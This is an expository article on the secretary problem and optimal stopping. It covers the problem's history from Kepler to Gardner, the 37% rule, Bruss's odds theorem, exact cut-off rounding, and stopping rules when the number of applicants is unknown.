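# The secretary problem and optimal stopping under random arrival order, and how group choice differs

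## The problem and its assumptions

The secretary problem is a problem in probability theory about when to stop searching. An employer has n applicants for one post. She interviews them one at a time, in random order, and after each interview she must either hire the applicant or reject that applicant for good. She can compare the applicants she has already met with one another, but she knows nothing about those still to come. She succeeds only if she hires the best of the n, so hiring the second best counts as a failure, just as hiring the worst does.

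If she hires early, she probably hasn't seen the best applicant yet, and if she hires late, she has probably already rejected them. The problem is famous because, with the best strategy, her chance of hiring the best applicant approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows, rather than falling to zero.

The secretary problem belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, which the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes as the study of when to take a given action, based on observations that arrive one after another, to maximize expected payoff or minimize expected cost. Other examples include deciding when to sell a house or stop proofreading a manuscript. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill lists the marriage problem, the dowry problem and the best-choice problem as other names for the secretary problem. Kabaeva, Logachov and Yambartsev (2025) report in *Bounds for the Success Probability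 in the Odds Theorem* that Russian speakers call it the problem of the choosy bride. They also warn that "marriage problem" in current English nearly always means the problem of pairing two groups of people by their preferences.

### Origins

The earliest practical case of the secretary problem that Ferguson (1989) could find, in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, is the astronomer Johannes Kepler's search for a second wife. Kepler's first wife died of cholera in 1611. He spent nearly two years considering eleven candidates, and described the search in a long letter to a Baron Strahlendorf in October 1613. The fifth candidate attracted him strongly, but his friends worried that she was an orphan without rank or dowry and persuaded him to propose to the fourth, who refused because he had waited too long. Kepler went on to consider all eleven and finally married the fifth. His search fits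 the secretary problem poorly, and Ferguson discusses which of its conditions he broke.

The mathematician Arthur Cayley came closer in 1875, with a lottery puzzle in the *Educational Times*. A player draws one of n tickets whose values he knows in advance. He may keep it or draw again from the remaining tickets, up to k draws, and he receives the value of the last ticket he drew. Like the employer, the player must decide when to stop, but a good ticket still earns him something when a better one remains. Ferguson reserves the name "secretary problem" for problems in which the payoff depends only on how the options rank against each other, which excludes Cayley's lottery.

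The secretary problem itself spread by word of mouth in the 1950s. Merrill Flood recalled presenting a version called the "fiancé problem" at a conference in January 1950, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller heard it in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who said he had heard it from someone else. It first appeared in print in February 1960, in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, which Samuels (1993) calls the field's "big bang" in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*. Gardner presented it as a game called googol. One player writes a different positive number on each of as many slips of paper as he likes, turns them face down and shuffles them. The other turns them over one by one and tries to stop at the largest. Kabaeva and colleagues point out that the column also gives an application, in which a woman expects to meet ten men who could be persuaded to propose within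 the year, and any man she refuses will not ask again.

In Googol, unlike in the employer's problem, the player who turns the slips sees the actual numbers, and an opponent has chosen them, perhaps to make the game hard. The solution in the March column ignored both differences and, as Samuels notes, assumed that only the order of the numbers mattered. Ferguson thought this was a real gap. He answered the question in his own title with "Nobody" and then set about closing the gap himself.

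Dennis Lindley seems to have been the first to solve the employer's version in a scientific journal, in 1961. In 1963 Eugene Dynkin treated it as a case of the more general problem of when to stop a random process whose future depends only on its present state. In 1966 John Gilbert and Mosteller published a long paper that introduced several new versions of the problem, including one in which the employer sees more than how the applicants rank. Ferguson reported in 1989 that each of the problem's standard conditions had been modified by at least one author.

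### Basic concepts

A stopping rule specifies, for everything the chooser might have seen by a given moment, whether she takes the present option or goes on. It can use anything she has seen so far, in any way, but nothing that comes later. In the notation of *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, if N is the number of the interview at which the search ends, then whether N equals k can depend only on the first k observations. "Hire the first applicant who is better than the first four" is a stopping rule, but "Hire the best applicant of the week" is not, because on Tuesday the chooser can't know whether a better applicant will come on Friday.

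At each interview, the employer learns the applicant's relative rank, which is their place among those seen so far. Suppose five applicants have the final ranks 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 in order of arrival, where 1 is the best. The employer sees only the relative ranks 1, 2, 1, 3, 2. The first applicant has relative rank 1 because no one came before. The third has it for beating the first two and is also the best of all five, but the employer cannot tell these cases apart by the relative rank alone.

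An applicant with relative rank 1, meaning better than everyone before, is called a record, or a "candidate" in many papers. An employer who wants only the best applicant has no reason to hire anyone but a record, because an applicant who is worse than an earlier one cannot be the best overall. The best of all n applicants is always the last record. The difficulty is that when a record arrives, the employer cannot tell whether it is the last.

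How much the chooser knows beyond ranks makes a large difference. *On Three Topics of the Secretary Problem* (Tamaki, 2017) defines the two extremes. In the no-information model, all n! orders of arrival are equally likely and the chooser sees only relative ranks. In the full-information model, she sees a value for each option and knows the continuous distribution from which the values are independently drawn. If the payoff depends only on rank, one can replace each value with its percentile and study only values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. An employer with no information may know that the fifth applicant beat the first four, but those four may all have been weak. With full information, she may know that the fifth applicant scored at the 98th percentile, and can calculate the chance that any remaining applicant will do better. Most real searches fall between these extremes, with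 partial information, which Hill considers the most difficult case.

The chooser always compares what she would get, on average, by taking the present option with the continuation value, which is what she expects to get if she refuses it and chooses well later. In the secretary problem the payoff is 1 for the best applicant and 0 for anyone else, so both values are probabilities. In *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates*, Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues (2026) apply this comparison to a version with two kinds of applicant. The chooser should accept a record if its chance of being the best of its kind is at least the expected reward from further search.

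The continuation value depends on decisions the chooser has not yet made, so backward induction calculates it starting from the end, where no decisions remain. Hill explains the method with a die game. A player may roll up to five times, can stop after any roll, and receives as many gold coins as the last roll shows.

- With one roll left there is nothing to decide, and the player expects 3.5 coins.
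- With two rolls left, the continuation value is therefore 3.5. The player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again. The game is then worth (4 + 5 + 6)/6 + (1/2)(3.5) = 4.25.
- With three left, the continuation value is 4.25, so a 4 is no longer good enough and the player should keep only a 5 or a 6.

Two more steps of the same kind give the complete plan for five rolls. The player accepts only a 5 or 6 on the first three rolls, a 4 or higher on the fourth, and any number on the fifth. This plan earns a little over 5.1 coins on average. The player becomes less demanding as the end approaches because the expected payoff from continuing falls.

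Cayley solved his lottery this way. The method needs a final decision to work back from, and some games don't have one. In Hill's example, a player can toss a coin for as long as they like and receives the proportion of heads at the moment of stopping. There is no final decision in this game because the player can always toss again.

### The seven assumptions

Ferguson states the classical problem as six conditions, all addressed to a "you" who decides alone. Having a single decision-maker is a further assumption, and this section discusses it first because so much changes when several people decide together.

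1. One chooser. A single person decides, and her ranking of the applicants is the only one that counts. In practice a panel of five may have to vote, or two business partners may each hold a veto. Two firms may also be interviewing the same people, so that each has to worry about losing an applicant to the other.

2. One hire. There is one post, and the search ends when somebody fills it. A firm opening a new branch may need three clerks. Taking a good one early then costs less, because two places remain, but the firm has to decide how quickly to use them up.

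3. No recall. Decisions are irrevocable: the employer cannot call back an applicant she has refused, or exchange one she has hired. Real employers say "we will let you know" and telephone on Thursday, when the applicant may or may not still be free. Kepler tried this twice, without success at number four and with success at number five. Samuels considers a limited form of recall in which the chooser can keep each option open for a fixed time, much like a job offer with a deadline. The house seller in *Optimal Stopping and Applications* shows what is at stake. Each offer costs c to wait for. After n offers, a seller without recall can have the latest offer minus nc, and a seller with recall can have the largest offer so far minus nc.

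4. Random order. Every order of arrival is equally likely, so the early interviews are a fair sample of the whole field. They stop being one if a recruitment agency sends its strongest people first, or if the keenest applicants book the earliest slots and are also the ablest. Somebody may even set the order on purpose, with a view to which applicant it will get hired.

5. Known n. The employer knows from the start how many applicants there are. Hill describes one who does not: she knows the largest number of salespeople who could be available, but not how many of them have already accepted other jobs. She may pass over a good applicant in the belief that many remain, and find that the corridor is empty.

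6. Relative ranks only. The employer can order everyone she has met from best to worst without ties, and she has nothing else to go on. This fails in one direction if every applicant sits a standard test and she knows how scores are distributed in the population. She is then close to full information. It fails in the opposite direction if she cannot compare some applicants at all. Ramsey and colleagues study two pools of equal size in which comparison is possible only within a pool, as it might be for a firm that would be glad of either the best lawyer or the best accountant but has no common scale for the two.

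7. A payoff only for the best. The employer gains 1 if she hires the best applicant and 0 otherwise, and interviews cost her nothing. Hardly any employer is like this. Most would be content with the second best of a hundred and very unhappy with the ninetieth, and a goal that reflects this is to make the expected final rank of the person hired as good as possible. Others would be satisfied with anyone in the top three, or would count the hours that each interview takes. Kepler, who kept looking after number four refused him, was evidently prepared to settle for someone other than his first choice.

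The last of the seven assumptions is the least realistic. It also simplifies the problem considerably, because the employer can ignore every applicant who is not a record. Even the rule for ending the search becomes unimportant. Gardner's rules require a player who has turned over all the slips to take the last one, but if that slip is not the largest, the player has already lost.

### Why a group is not a larger chooser

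A hiring committee can be treated as a single employer if its members all rank the applicants in the same way and want the same thing. Once they disagree, there may be no single "best applicant". Kepler and his friends, for example, saw the same eleven women but disagreed about which was the better match. A vote may not settle such a disagreement, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Disagreement also changes what each member has to consider. Suppose a committee of three needs two yes votes to hire, and one member finds the present applicant good but not outstanding. To decide how to vote, she must predict whom the committee will hire if it refuses this applicant. That depends on how demanding her two colleagues will be in later interviews, which depends in turn on what they expect from her. A lone employer who works backwards from the last interview has to predict only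 her own decisions, which will serve her own aims. For the committee member, the continuation value (what she can expect if the search goes on) can be low even when excellent applicants are still to come, because her colleagues may vote them down. She may therefore have good reason to accept someone she would have refused if the choice had been hers alone.

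## One employer hiring the best of n applicants

When all seven assumptions hold, the employer's best strategy is to interview a first batch of applicants, reject all of them, and then hire the first record she meets. If there are many applicants, the batch should be about 37% of them, and her chance of hiring the best is also about 37%. If she instead picked one of 100 applicants at random, her chance would be 1%.

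### Three applicants

Three applicants can arrive in six orders, so one can check a rule against each order. Suppose the employer refuses the first applicant and then hires the next one who is better than all earlier applicants. In the table, 1 is the best applicant and 3 is the worst.

| Order of arrival | What the employer does | Hires the best? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Refuses the best, then meets no record | No |
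| 1, 3, 2 | Refuses the best, then meets no record | No |
| 2, 1, 3 | Hires at the second interview | Yes |
| 2, 3, 1 | Passes over the second applicant, hires the third | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | Hires at the second interview | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | Hires the second best at the second interview | No |

The rule succeeds in three of the six orders, so its probability of success is 1/2. Always hiring the first applicant succeeds in only two orders, as does always waiting for the third. The rule does better because it uses the first applicant as a standard for judging the other two.

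She can still fail in two ways. If the best applicant comes first, she refuses that person while setting her standard. If the worst comes first and the second best follows, she hires the second best because her standard is too low. With a longer first batch, she is more likely to refuse the best applicant but less likely to hire too soon. The general solution is the batch size that balances these risks.

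### Why there is a single cut-off

Only a record can be the best of all n applicants, so the employer must decide whether to hire each record based on how likely it is to be the best overall.

Suppose the applicant at interview i is a record, meaning the best of the first i. This applicant is the best of all n exactly when the overall best is among the first i. The overall best is equally likely to be at any of the n positions, and the order of the first i applicants doesn't affect whether they include the overall best, so the probability is i/n. With 100 applicants, a record at interview 10 has a 10% chance of being the overall best, and a record at interview 90 has a 90% chance.

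The employer has to compare i/n with the continuation value, which here is her chance of success if she goes on. Gusein-Zade (2024) argues in *The Fastidious Bride* that the continuation value can never rise as the search goes on. An employer who has just refused applicant i can always ignore applicant i + 1 too, so her chance of success is at least as high as it would be after refusing applicant i + 1. After the last interview, the continuation value is zero.

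So the value of hiring a record rises steadily from 1/n to 1, while the value of continuing never rises and ends at 0, which means the two cross once. The employer should reject every applicant before the crossing, including records, and then hire the first record she meets.

Five applicants are enough to see the crossing. Backward induction gives the continuation values:

- After refusing the fourth applicant, the employer succeeds only if the fifth is the best of all, which has probability 1/5, or 0.2.
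- After refusing the third, she finds that the fourth is a record with probability 1/4. Hiring that record succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise she goes on, with a chance of 0.2. Her overall chance is (1/4)(0.8) + (3/4)(0.2) = 0.35.
- After refusing the second, she finds that the third is a record with probability 1/3, and her chance is (1/3)(0.6) + (2/3)(0.35) = 0.433.
- After refusing the first, her chance is still 0.433, because she should refuse the second applicant whatever happens.

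| Interview | Chance of success if she hires a record here | Chance of success if she goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

With five applicants, then, she should refuse two and hire the next record. At the second interview the decision is close, 0.4 against 0.433.

The continuation value depends only on how many interviews remain. The chance that applicant 50 beats the first 49 is the same however those 49 ranked against each other. Under random order, an employer therefore has no reason to move her cut-off, even if five records in her first ten interviews make the field seem to be improving.

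### The chance of success

Let m be the number of applicants the employer refuses at the start. The best applicant is at interview i with probability 1/n. If i is m or less, the employer refuses the best applicant and fails. If i is greater than m, she succeeds exactly when she has hired no one before interview i. This happens exactly when the best of the first i − 1 applicants was among the first m, which has probability m/(i − 1).

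Adding up over all positions i from m + 1 to n gives

P(m) = (m/n) × (1/m + 1/(m + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)).

With n = 3 and m = 1, the formula gives (1/3)(1 + 1/2) = 1/2, which matches the list of six orders. The formula does not cover m = 0, where the employer hires the first applicant and succeeds with probability 1/n.

To find the best m, one can ask what happens when the employer refuses one more applicant. As Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, works out, moving from m to m + 1 changes her chance of success by

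(1/n) × (1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/(n − 1) − 1).

She gains by refusing one more applicant as long as 1/(m + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) is greater than 1, so the best m is the first at which this sum is 1 or less. Lindley used the same criterion in 1961. For two applicants, refusing none and refusing one are equally good. For every larger n there is exactly one best m, because a tie would require the sum to equal exactly 1, and a sum of two or more consecutive fractions of this kind is never a whole number.

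For large n, the sum 1/m + … + 1/(n − 1) is close to the area under the curve 1/t between m and n, which is the natural logarithm ln(n/m). If x = m/n is the fraction of applicants refused at the start, the chance of success is then close to

x ln(1/x) = −x ln x.

The derivative of this expression is −ln x − 1, which is zero when x = 1/e, or about 0.368. At that point ln(1/x) = 1, so the chance of success equals x, which is also 1/e. So 37% is both the share of applicants to refuse and the probability of success.

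| Applicants (n) | Refuse at the start (m) | Chance of hiring the best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.371 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.368 |

The woman in Gardner's column, who expects ten proposals, should therefore refuse the first three men and accept the next one who is better than all of them. Her chance of accepting the best is 40%. With 1,000 suitors instead of ten, her chance would be only three percentage points lower.

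The exact batch size matters little because the curve −x ln x is flat near its top. With many applicants, an employer who refuses either the first quarter or the first half has a 34.7% chance of success. Refusing only the first tenth lowers the chance to 23%.

### How the search ends

Even with the best rule, the employer usually fails. For large n there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability 1/e, about 37%, she hires the best applicant.
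- With probability 1/e, the best applicant was in the first batch and she has refused them.
- With the remaining probability, about 26%, she hires a record and a better applicant comes later.

The middle outcome is the worst in practice. If the best applicant was in the first batch, no later applicant can be a record, so the employer interviews everyone and reaches the last applicant with the post still open. Whether she hires this person is irrelevant in the classical problem but would matter a good deal to a real employer. The last applicant is equally likely to be anyone except the best, so their average rank in a field of 100 is 51. An employer who cares about the expected rank of the person she hires needs a different rule.

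The search is also long. Demers (2018), in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*, studied the expected number of interviews, which he thought useful for anyone who has to schedule them. For any j from m to n − 1, the search continues past interview j exactly when the best of the first j applicants was among the first m, who were all refused. This has probability m/j. Setting j = 2m gives 1/2, so half of all searches continue past interview 2m. With 100 applicants and m = 37, a quarter of searches end by about interview 49, and half by interview 74.

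The average length follows from the same probabilities. It equals the sum, over every j from 0 to n − 1, of the chance that the search continues past interview j. The first m of these chances are all 1, because the employer never stops within the first batch. The others are m/m, m/(m + 1) and so on up to m/(n − 1), and their sum is n times the chance of success. The average number of interviews is therefore

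m + n × P(m).

For large n, both terms are close to n/e, so the average is about 2n/e, or 0.74n. That is about 7 interviews for ten applicants and 74 for a hundred. An employer who remembers only the "37% rule" may plan for about half the interviews she will hold on average.

The rule also disadvantages applicants in the first batch, who have no chance of getting the job. If applicants knew the rule and could choose their own slots, they would avoid the early ones, and the order of arrival would no longer be random.

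### The odds theorem

Bruss (2000) found a shorter way to derive the same solution in *Sum the Odds to One and Stop*, and his method also solves many other problems. He begins with a game in which a die is tossed a fixed number of times and a player tries to announce the last six at the moment it appears. At each six, the player has to guess whether any more will come.

The employer's problem has the same form. Each interview is a trial, a record is a success, and the best applicant is the last record, so she wants to stop on the last success.

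Suppose there are n independent trials. Trial k succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, where both may differ from trial to trial. The odds of success are r = p/q, so a fair die has odds of 1/5 for a six. Bruss's odds theorem gives the best rule:

1. Start with the odds of the last trial and add the odds of earlier trials, working backwards, until the sum reaches 1 or more. Let s be the trial at which this happens. If the sum never reaches 1, let s be the first trial.
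2. Ignore everything before trial s, and stop on the first success from trial s onwards.
3. The chance of winning is Q × R, where Q is the product of all the failure probabilities from trial s to the end, and R is the sum of the odds over the same trials.

A player who takes the first success from trial s onwards wins exactly when those trials contain only one success. The probability that trial j is the only success is the p of trial j times the q of each of the others, which equals the odds of trial j times Q. Adding these probabilities over all trials from s onwards gives the formula in step 3, Q × R.

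Comparing two choices shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose a success has just appeared, and let Q and R now cover only the trials still to come. If the player stops, they win when no further success appears, which has probability Q. If they go on and take the next success, they win with probability Q × R. Stopping is therefore better when R is less than 1 and worse when R is more than 1. R can only shrink as trials run out, so once stopping is better, it stays better. The trials are independent, so nothing the player has already seen changes these probabilities.

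For the die, five tosses bring the sum to exactly 1. Two starting points are equally good only when the sum is exactly 1, and here the player can begin five or six tosses from the end, with a 40% chance of winning either way.

The method also works when the odds vary. In another of Bruss's examples, a casino throws n dice on the first toss, n − 1 on the next, and so on down to a single die. The player must announce the last toss that shows at least one six. Counting back from the end, the odds are 1/5, 11/25 and 91/125, and the running sums are 0.2, 0.64 and 1.368, so the player should announce the first of the last three tosses that shows a six. This strategy wins with probability 0.458 whenever the game has at least three tosses.

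To apply the theorem to hiring, the employer needs only the chance that applicant k is a record. This is 1/k, since the best of the first k applicants is equally likely to be at any of the k positions. The odds are therefore 1/k divided by (k − 1)/k, or 1/(k − 1). With ten applicants, the odds for interviews 10 back to 5 are 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4, which add up to 0.996. Interview 4 adds 1/3 and brings the sum past 1, to 1.329, so she should refuse the first three applicants and start accepting records at interview 4.

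Her chance of success is this sum times the product (3/4)(4/5)…(9/10). The product cancels to 3/10, so the answer is 0.3 × 1.329 = 0.399, as before. The sum of 0.996 was very close to 1, so refusing four applicants instead of three is almost as good, at 0.398.

This solution uses only the independence of records, which probabilists had long known. Bruss believed that everyone had overlooked the solution until he published it in 1984. He adds that even then he did not see the general theorem behind it.

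The theorem also covers some departures from the classical assumptions. In one, which Bruss takes from Hsiau and Yang, applicants come in groups, and the employer can choose anyone in the present group but cannot go back to an earlier one. A success is now a group whose best member beats everyone in the earlier groups, and its odds are the size of the group divided by the number of people who came before it. Suppose 100 applicants come in 20 daily groups of five, and the employer decides at the end of each day. The odds for day k are 5 divided by 5(k − 1), or 1/(k − 1), the same as for 20 single applicants. She should refuse everyone for seven days, and her chance of hiring the best is then 38.4%, only slightly more than the 37.1% she would have if she had to decide after each interview.

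The theorem also explains why 1/e appears in so many stopping problems. When many trials each have a small chance of success and their odds add up to about 1, the number of successes approximately follows the Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives exactly one success a probability of 1/e. Bruss argues that the way records thin out over time has little to do with why 1/e appears. For the employer, the expected number of records after the first batch is about ln(n/m), and Demers obtains the cut-off m = n/e by setting this number equal to 1.

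Bruss later proved that the player's chance of winning is greater than 1/e if the odds of all the trials add up to at least 1. Kabaeva and colleagues have since found sharper limits that also use the starting trial s and the sum R. The chance of winning equals their upper limit, R/(1 + R), only if just one trial from s onwards can succeed. For ten applicants, their limits on the employer's chance are 0.397 and 0.571. The true value, 0.399, is close to the lower limit because the chances of success are spread over several interviews.

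Independence is essential to the theorem, but it often fails when the employer does not know how many applicants will come, since the number of early arrivals may indicate how many will follow.

### The exact cut-off

For large n, the employer should refuse about the first n/e applicants, but n/e is never a whole number. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Secretary problem* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to refuse the first m applicants, with m/n as close as possible to 1/e. It also gives the exact expression to maximize. The rule of thumb is nearly optimal for large n, but it does not always give the best m. With seven applicants, n/e is about 2.58, which rounds to 3, but the correct number is 2, as listed in sequence *A054404* of the OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences. Refusing two gives a 0.414 chance of hiring the best applicant, and refusing three gives 0.407.

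Three papers from 2026 settle most of what remained unclear about the rounding. They start from Julian Havil's observation, in a 2003 book, that the convergents of 1/e seemed to give exact solutions. Convergents are the ordinary fractions produced by writing 1/e as a continued fraction, a chain of fractions nested inside each other, and cutting the chain off after more and more steps. They lie unusually close to 1/e and include 1/3, 3/8, 4/11, 7/19, 32/87 and 39/106. In Havil's pattern, 3/8 means that an employer with 8 applicants refuses the first 3. Likewise, the employer refuses the first 4 of 11 applicants and the first 7 of 19.

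Sánchez Galán proved in June 2026 that the pattern holds for every convergent whose denominator is at least 3. The best m depends on whether certain sums of fractions are above or below 1. He bounds each fraction 1/j above and below by logarithms, chosen so that nearly all the terms cancel when he adds them up. This shows that m is best whenever n/e lies between about m − 0.21 and m + 0.58. For a convergent, n/e is within 1/8 of m, which is inside this range. The same inequalities also give the best m for many other values of n, including n = 7.

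The convergent 4/11 fits Kepler's search among eleven women. Ferguson noticed that under the rule, Kepler would have refused the first four, so the fifth, whom he married, was the first he could have accepted. Ferguson suggests that knowing the theory might have saved Kepler a lot of trouble.

In *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems* (2026), Sánchez Galán showed that once n is large enough, the best m is always one of the two whole numbers on either side of n/e, and that adding 0.316 to n/e and rounding down nearly always gives the right one. The constant, (1 − 1/e)/2, comes from the small difference between the sum of fractions and the logarithm that replaces it for large n. Gilbert and Mosteller's work in the 1960s had already given n/e + 0.316 as an upper limit on m.

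The employer should therefore round n/e up for about 31.6% of all values of n and down for the rest. Rounding to the nearest whole number would round up half the time, so it would give the wrong m for about 18% of values.

The formula can fail when n/e + 0.316 is extremely close to a whole number. With 97 applicants it equals 36.0004, which suggests refusing 36. But the deciding sum, 1/36 + … + 1/96, is 0.99998, just under 1, so the correct number is 35. Grau Ribas (2013), in *A226082*, had already listed 97 as an exception to a nearly identical formula, along with 1,361, 24,586 and 73,757. As n grows, the band in which the new formula can fail narrows, and the share of values inside it shrinks to zero.

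The same paper links this problem to another classic one. Suppose n guests leave their hats at a door and get them back at random. The number of ways in which nobody receives their own hat is the derangement number of n, and its share of all n! ways is very close to 1/e. Sánchez Galán shows that for every sufficiently large n, an employer with n! applicants should refuse exactly this many at the start. The match already holds for four guests. There are 24 ways to return the hats, nobody gets their own in 9 of them, and an employer with 24 applicants should refuse the first 9.

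In November 2026, Grau Ribas and Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Second-Order Threshold and Value Asymptotics in Multiple-Stopping Secretary Problems*, worked out how quickly the chance of success approaches 1/e. Their main subject is an employer with several chances to pick the best, but with a single chance the answer is

1/e + 0.316/n,

with an error of order 1/n². The constant is again (1 − 1/e)/2. For 100 applicants the approximation gives 0.37104, which agrees with the exact value to five decimal places.

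They also show that rounding n/e the wrong way lowers the chance of success by only an amount of order 1/n². An employer with 100 applicants who rejects the first 36 instead of the first 37 reduces her chance of hiring the best from 0.37104 to 0.37101.

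## An unknown number of applicants

An employer can refuse the first 37% of applicants only if she knows how many are coming. If she expects 100 and plans to refuse the first 37, but only 30 turn up, she will refuse them all. If she expects ten and refuses the first three, but 1,000 turn up, she will almost certainly hire too soon, and her chance of hiring the best applicant is 1.8%.

Only the fifth assumption changes here. The order of arrival is still random and the employer still wants only the best, but she learns that an applicant was the last only when no one else arrives.

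### No rule works for every n

If the employer knows nothing about n, no rule guarantees her even a 1% chance of success for every n. *The secretary returns* (2014) gives a short argument for the case where she never randomizes. If she refuses the first applicant, she fails when n = 1, and if she accepts the first applicant, she succeeds with probability 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

Randomizing doesn't solve her problem either, though this takes longer to prove. The result is implicit in *The secretary problem with an unknown number of candidates* (Abdel-hamid, Bather and Trustrum, 1982), and *Degree-Parameterized Analysis of Sampling-Based Online Matching* (Xu, 2026) gives a self-contained proof.

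The first step is to describe every sensible rule by a list of probabilities, one for each interview. The probability q(t) is the chance that she hires applicant t if that applicant is a record and the post is still open. This list is enough because, as with known n, only records matter, and how the earlier applicants ranked against each other makes no difference. She has to choose all these probabilities without knowing n.

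Let s(t) be the probability that the post is still open when applicant t arrives. Then s(1) = 1. Applicant t is a record with probability 1/t, so

s(t + 1) = s(t) × (1 − q(t)/t).

To succeed at interview t, the employer must still have the post open, meet a record, hire that applicant, and turn out to have hired the best of all n. These have probabilities s(t), 1/t, q(t) and t/n, and their product is s(t)q(t)/n. Adding up over all interviews gives

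P(n) = [s(1)q(1) + s(2)q(2) + … + s(n)q(n)] / n.

Her chance of success is therefore the average of s(t)q(t) over the first n interviews. Xu shows that this average approaches zero as n grows, whatever list she chose. s(t) never rises, so it must approach some limit.

- If the limit is zero, then s(t)q(t) shrinks to zero as well, and so does its average. This employer is sure to hire eventually, so in a large enough field she has nearly always hired before most of the applicants arrive.
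- If the limit is above zero, there is a lasting chance that she never hires anyone. That is possible only if the infinite sum q(1)/1 + q(2)/2 + q(3)/3 + … is finite, so beyond some interview M the rest of the sum is smaller than any ε we care to name. For t up to n, q(t)/n is at most q(t)/t, so the interviews after M add at most ε to P(n). The first M interviews add at most M/n, which vanishes as n grows. This employer accepts late records too rarely to benefit from a large field.

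The proof depends on refusals being final. *The secretary returns* also considers a version in which each applicant arrives twice. An employer who waits until the best applicant so far returns, then hires that person, succeeds with probability at least 2/3 without knowing n.

### A known upper limit

Most employers can put an upper limit on the number of applicants. In *Minimax-Optimal Stop Rules and Distributions in Secretary Problems*, Hill and Krengel (1991) derived the highest probability of success that an employer can guarantee if she knows only that n is at most N. This probability falls very slowly as N grows, in proportion to 1/log N. They put it at about one in five if she knows only that between 1 and 100 people will apply.

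She can't count on much more than this, because n might follow an unhelpful distribution that Abdel-hamid and colleagues constructed. The chance that exactly k people come is proportional to 1/(k + 1) for k below N, and proportional to 1 for N itself. The chance that applicant i comes and is the best of everyone is then 1/(iH), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For every i, this is 1/H times the chance that applicant i would be a record. So no interview is a better place to hire than any other, and the employer's chance of success is 1/H times the chance that she would hire somebody in a full field of N. Her chance of success can't exceed 1/H, and she reaches 1/H by hiring the first applicant. For N = 100 that is 0.193, and for N = 1,000,000 it is still 0.069.

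By randomizing, she can get most of the way to this ceiling. If she chooses her probabilities so that s(t)q(t) stays constant, her chance of success is the same for every n. For N = 100, the largest possible constant is 0.162. She then hires the first applicant with probability 0.162, and her probability of accepting a record rises steadily to 1 at interview 100.

### A known distribution

An employer who has filled similar posts before may have a fair idea of how likely each value of n is. In *The best choice problem for a random number of objects*, Presman and Sonin (1972) treated n as a random number with a known distribution. They identified a class of distributions for which the best rule is fairly simple, and solved the problem for the uniform, Poisson and geometric distributions. In all three cases, the employer should reject an initial group of applicants and then hire the next record.

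In the uniform case, n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. Suppose the employer refuses the first xN applicants, and yN applicants actually come. If y is less than x, she has refused everyone. Otherwise the formula for known n applies, and her chance of success is close to (x/y) ln(y/x). Averaging this over all y between x and 1 gives

(x/2) × (ln(1/x))².

The derivative is zero when ln(1/x) = 2, so the best x is 1/e², or about 0.135. Her chance of success is then 2/e², or about 0.27. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (2018) gives the same two values.

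If at most 100 applicants can come, she should refuse the first 13, and her chance of hiring the best one is 27.8%. Refusing the first 37, as she would if she knew that all 100 were coming, would lower it to about 19%. She has to start accepting early because there may be few applicants, so when there are many, she often hires too soon.

The more likely a large field is, the closer the cut-off comes to 37% of N. In one of a family of such cases that Sánchez Galán worked out, the probability of n applicants is proportional to n, and the employer should refuse about 20% of N. A Poisson distribution with a large mean barely reduces the employer's chance of hiring the best applicant, because n then rarely differs from its mean by a large percentage. The cut-off approaches 1/e of the mean, and with a mean of 100 Sánchez Galán's correction gives 36 refusals instead of 37.

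### When the best rule has gaps

With other distributions a single cut-off may not be enough. *A Stackelberg Game based on the Secretary Problem* (2024) offers a simple example, in which n is either 2 or some very large number N, each with probability 1/2. We can work backwards:

- If a third applicant arrives, the employer knows that N are coming. She should then use the classical rule, refuse everyone up to about N/e, and expect to succeed with probability 1/e, or 0.37.
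- If the second applicant is a record, hiring that person succeeds with probability of about 1/2, since there is an even chance that nobody else is coming. Going on succeeds with probability of about 1/2 × 0.37 = 0.18. She should hire.
- Hiring the first applicant succeeds with probability of about 1/4. Refusing and then following the plan above succeeds with probability of about 0.34. She should refuse.

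So she should accept a record at interview 2, refuse every record from interview 3 until about N/e, and then start accepting again. Bruss and others call the separate stretches where records should be accepted "stopping islands".

With known n, a record at interview i has an i/n chance of being the best overall, and this chance rises with every interview. With unknown n, the employer also learns about the size of the field from each arrival. In this example, she learns from the third arrival that the field is huge, and a record's chance of being the best drops from about 1/2 to 3/N. Petruccelli gave a sufficient condition for a single cut-off to be optimal: once the probability that exactly k applicants come is larger than the probability that applicant k + 1 comes and is the best of all, it stays larger as k increases. The example fails this condition because the first probability is larger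 at k = 2 but smaller at k = 3.

The best rule can have infinitely many gaps. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) showed that an employer who wants a simpler rule can always find a single cut-off that gives her at least 1/e of the best possible chance. This guarantee is weak, and she may well do better. In the example, the best single cut-off succeeds with probability about 0.25, against 0.34 for the full rule. The paper also considered an employer who knows only how many people applied in earlier searches. To get within ε of the best possible chance, she needs roughly 1/ε² past searches, and this number hardly depends on how many people might apply.

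Still, Zhang and Jaillet's result is a share of the best possible chance, which may itself be small. Under the distribution that Abdel-hamid and colleagues constructed, that chance is only 1/H.

### The 1/e-law

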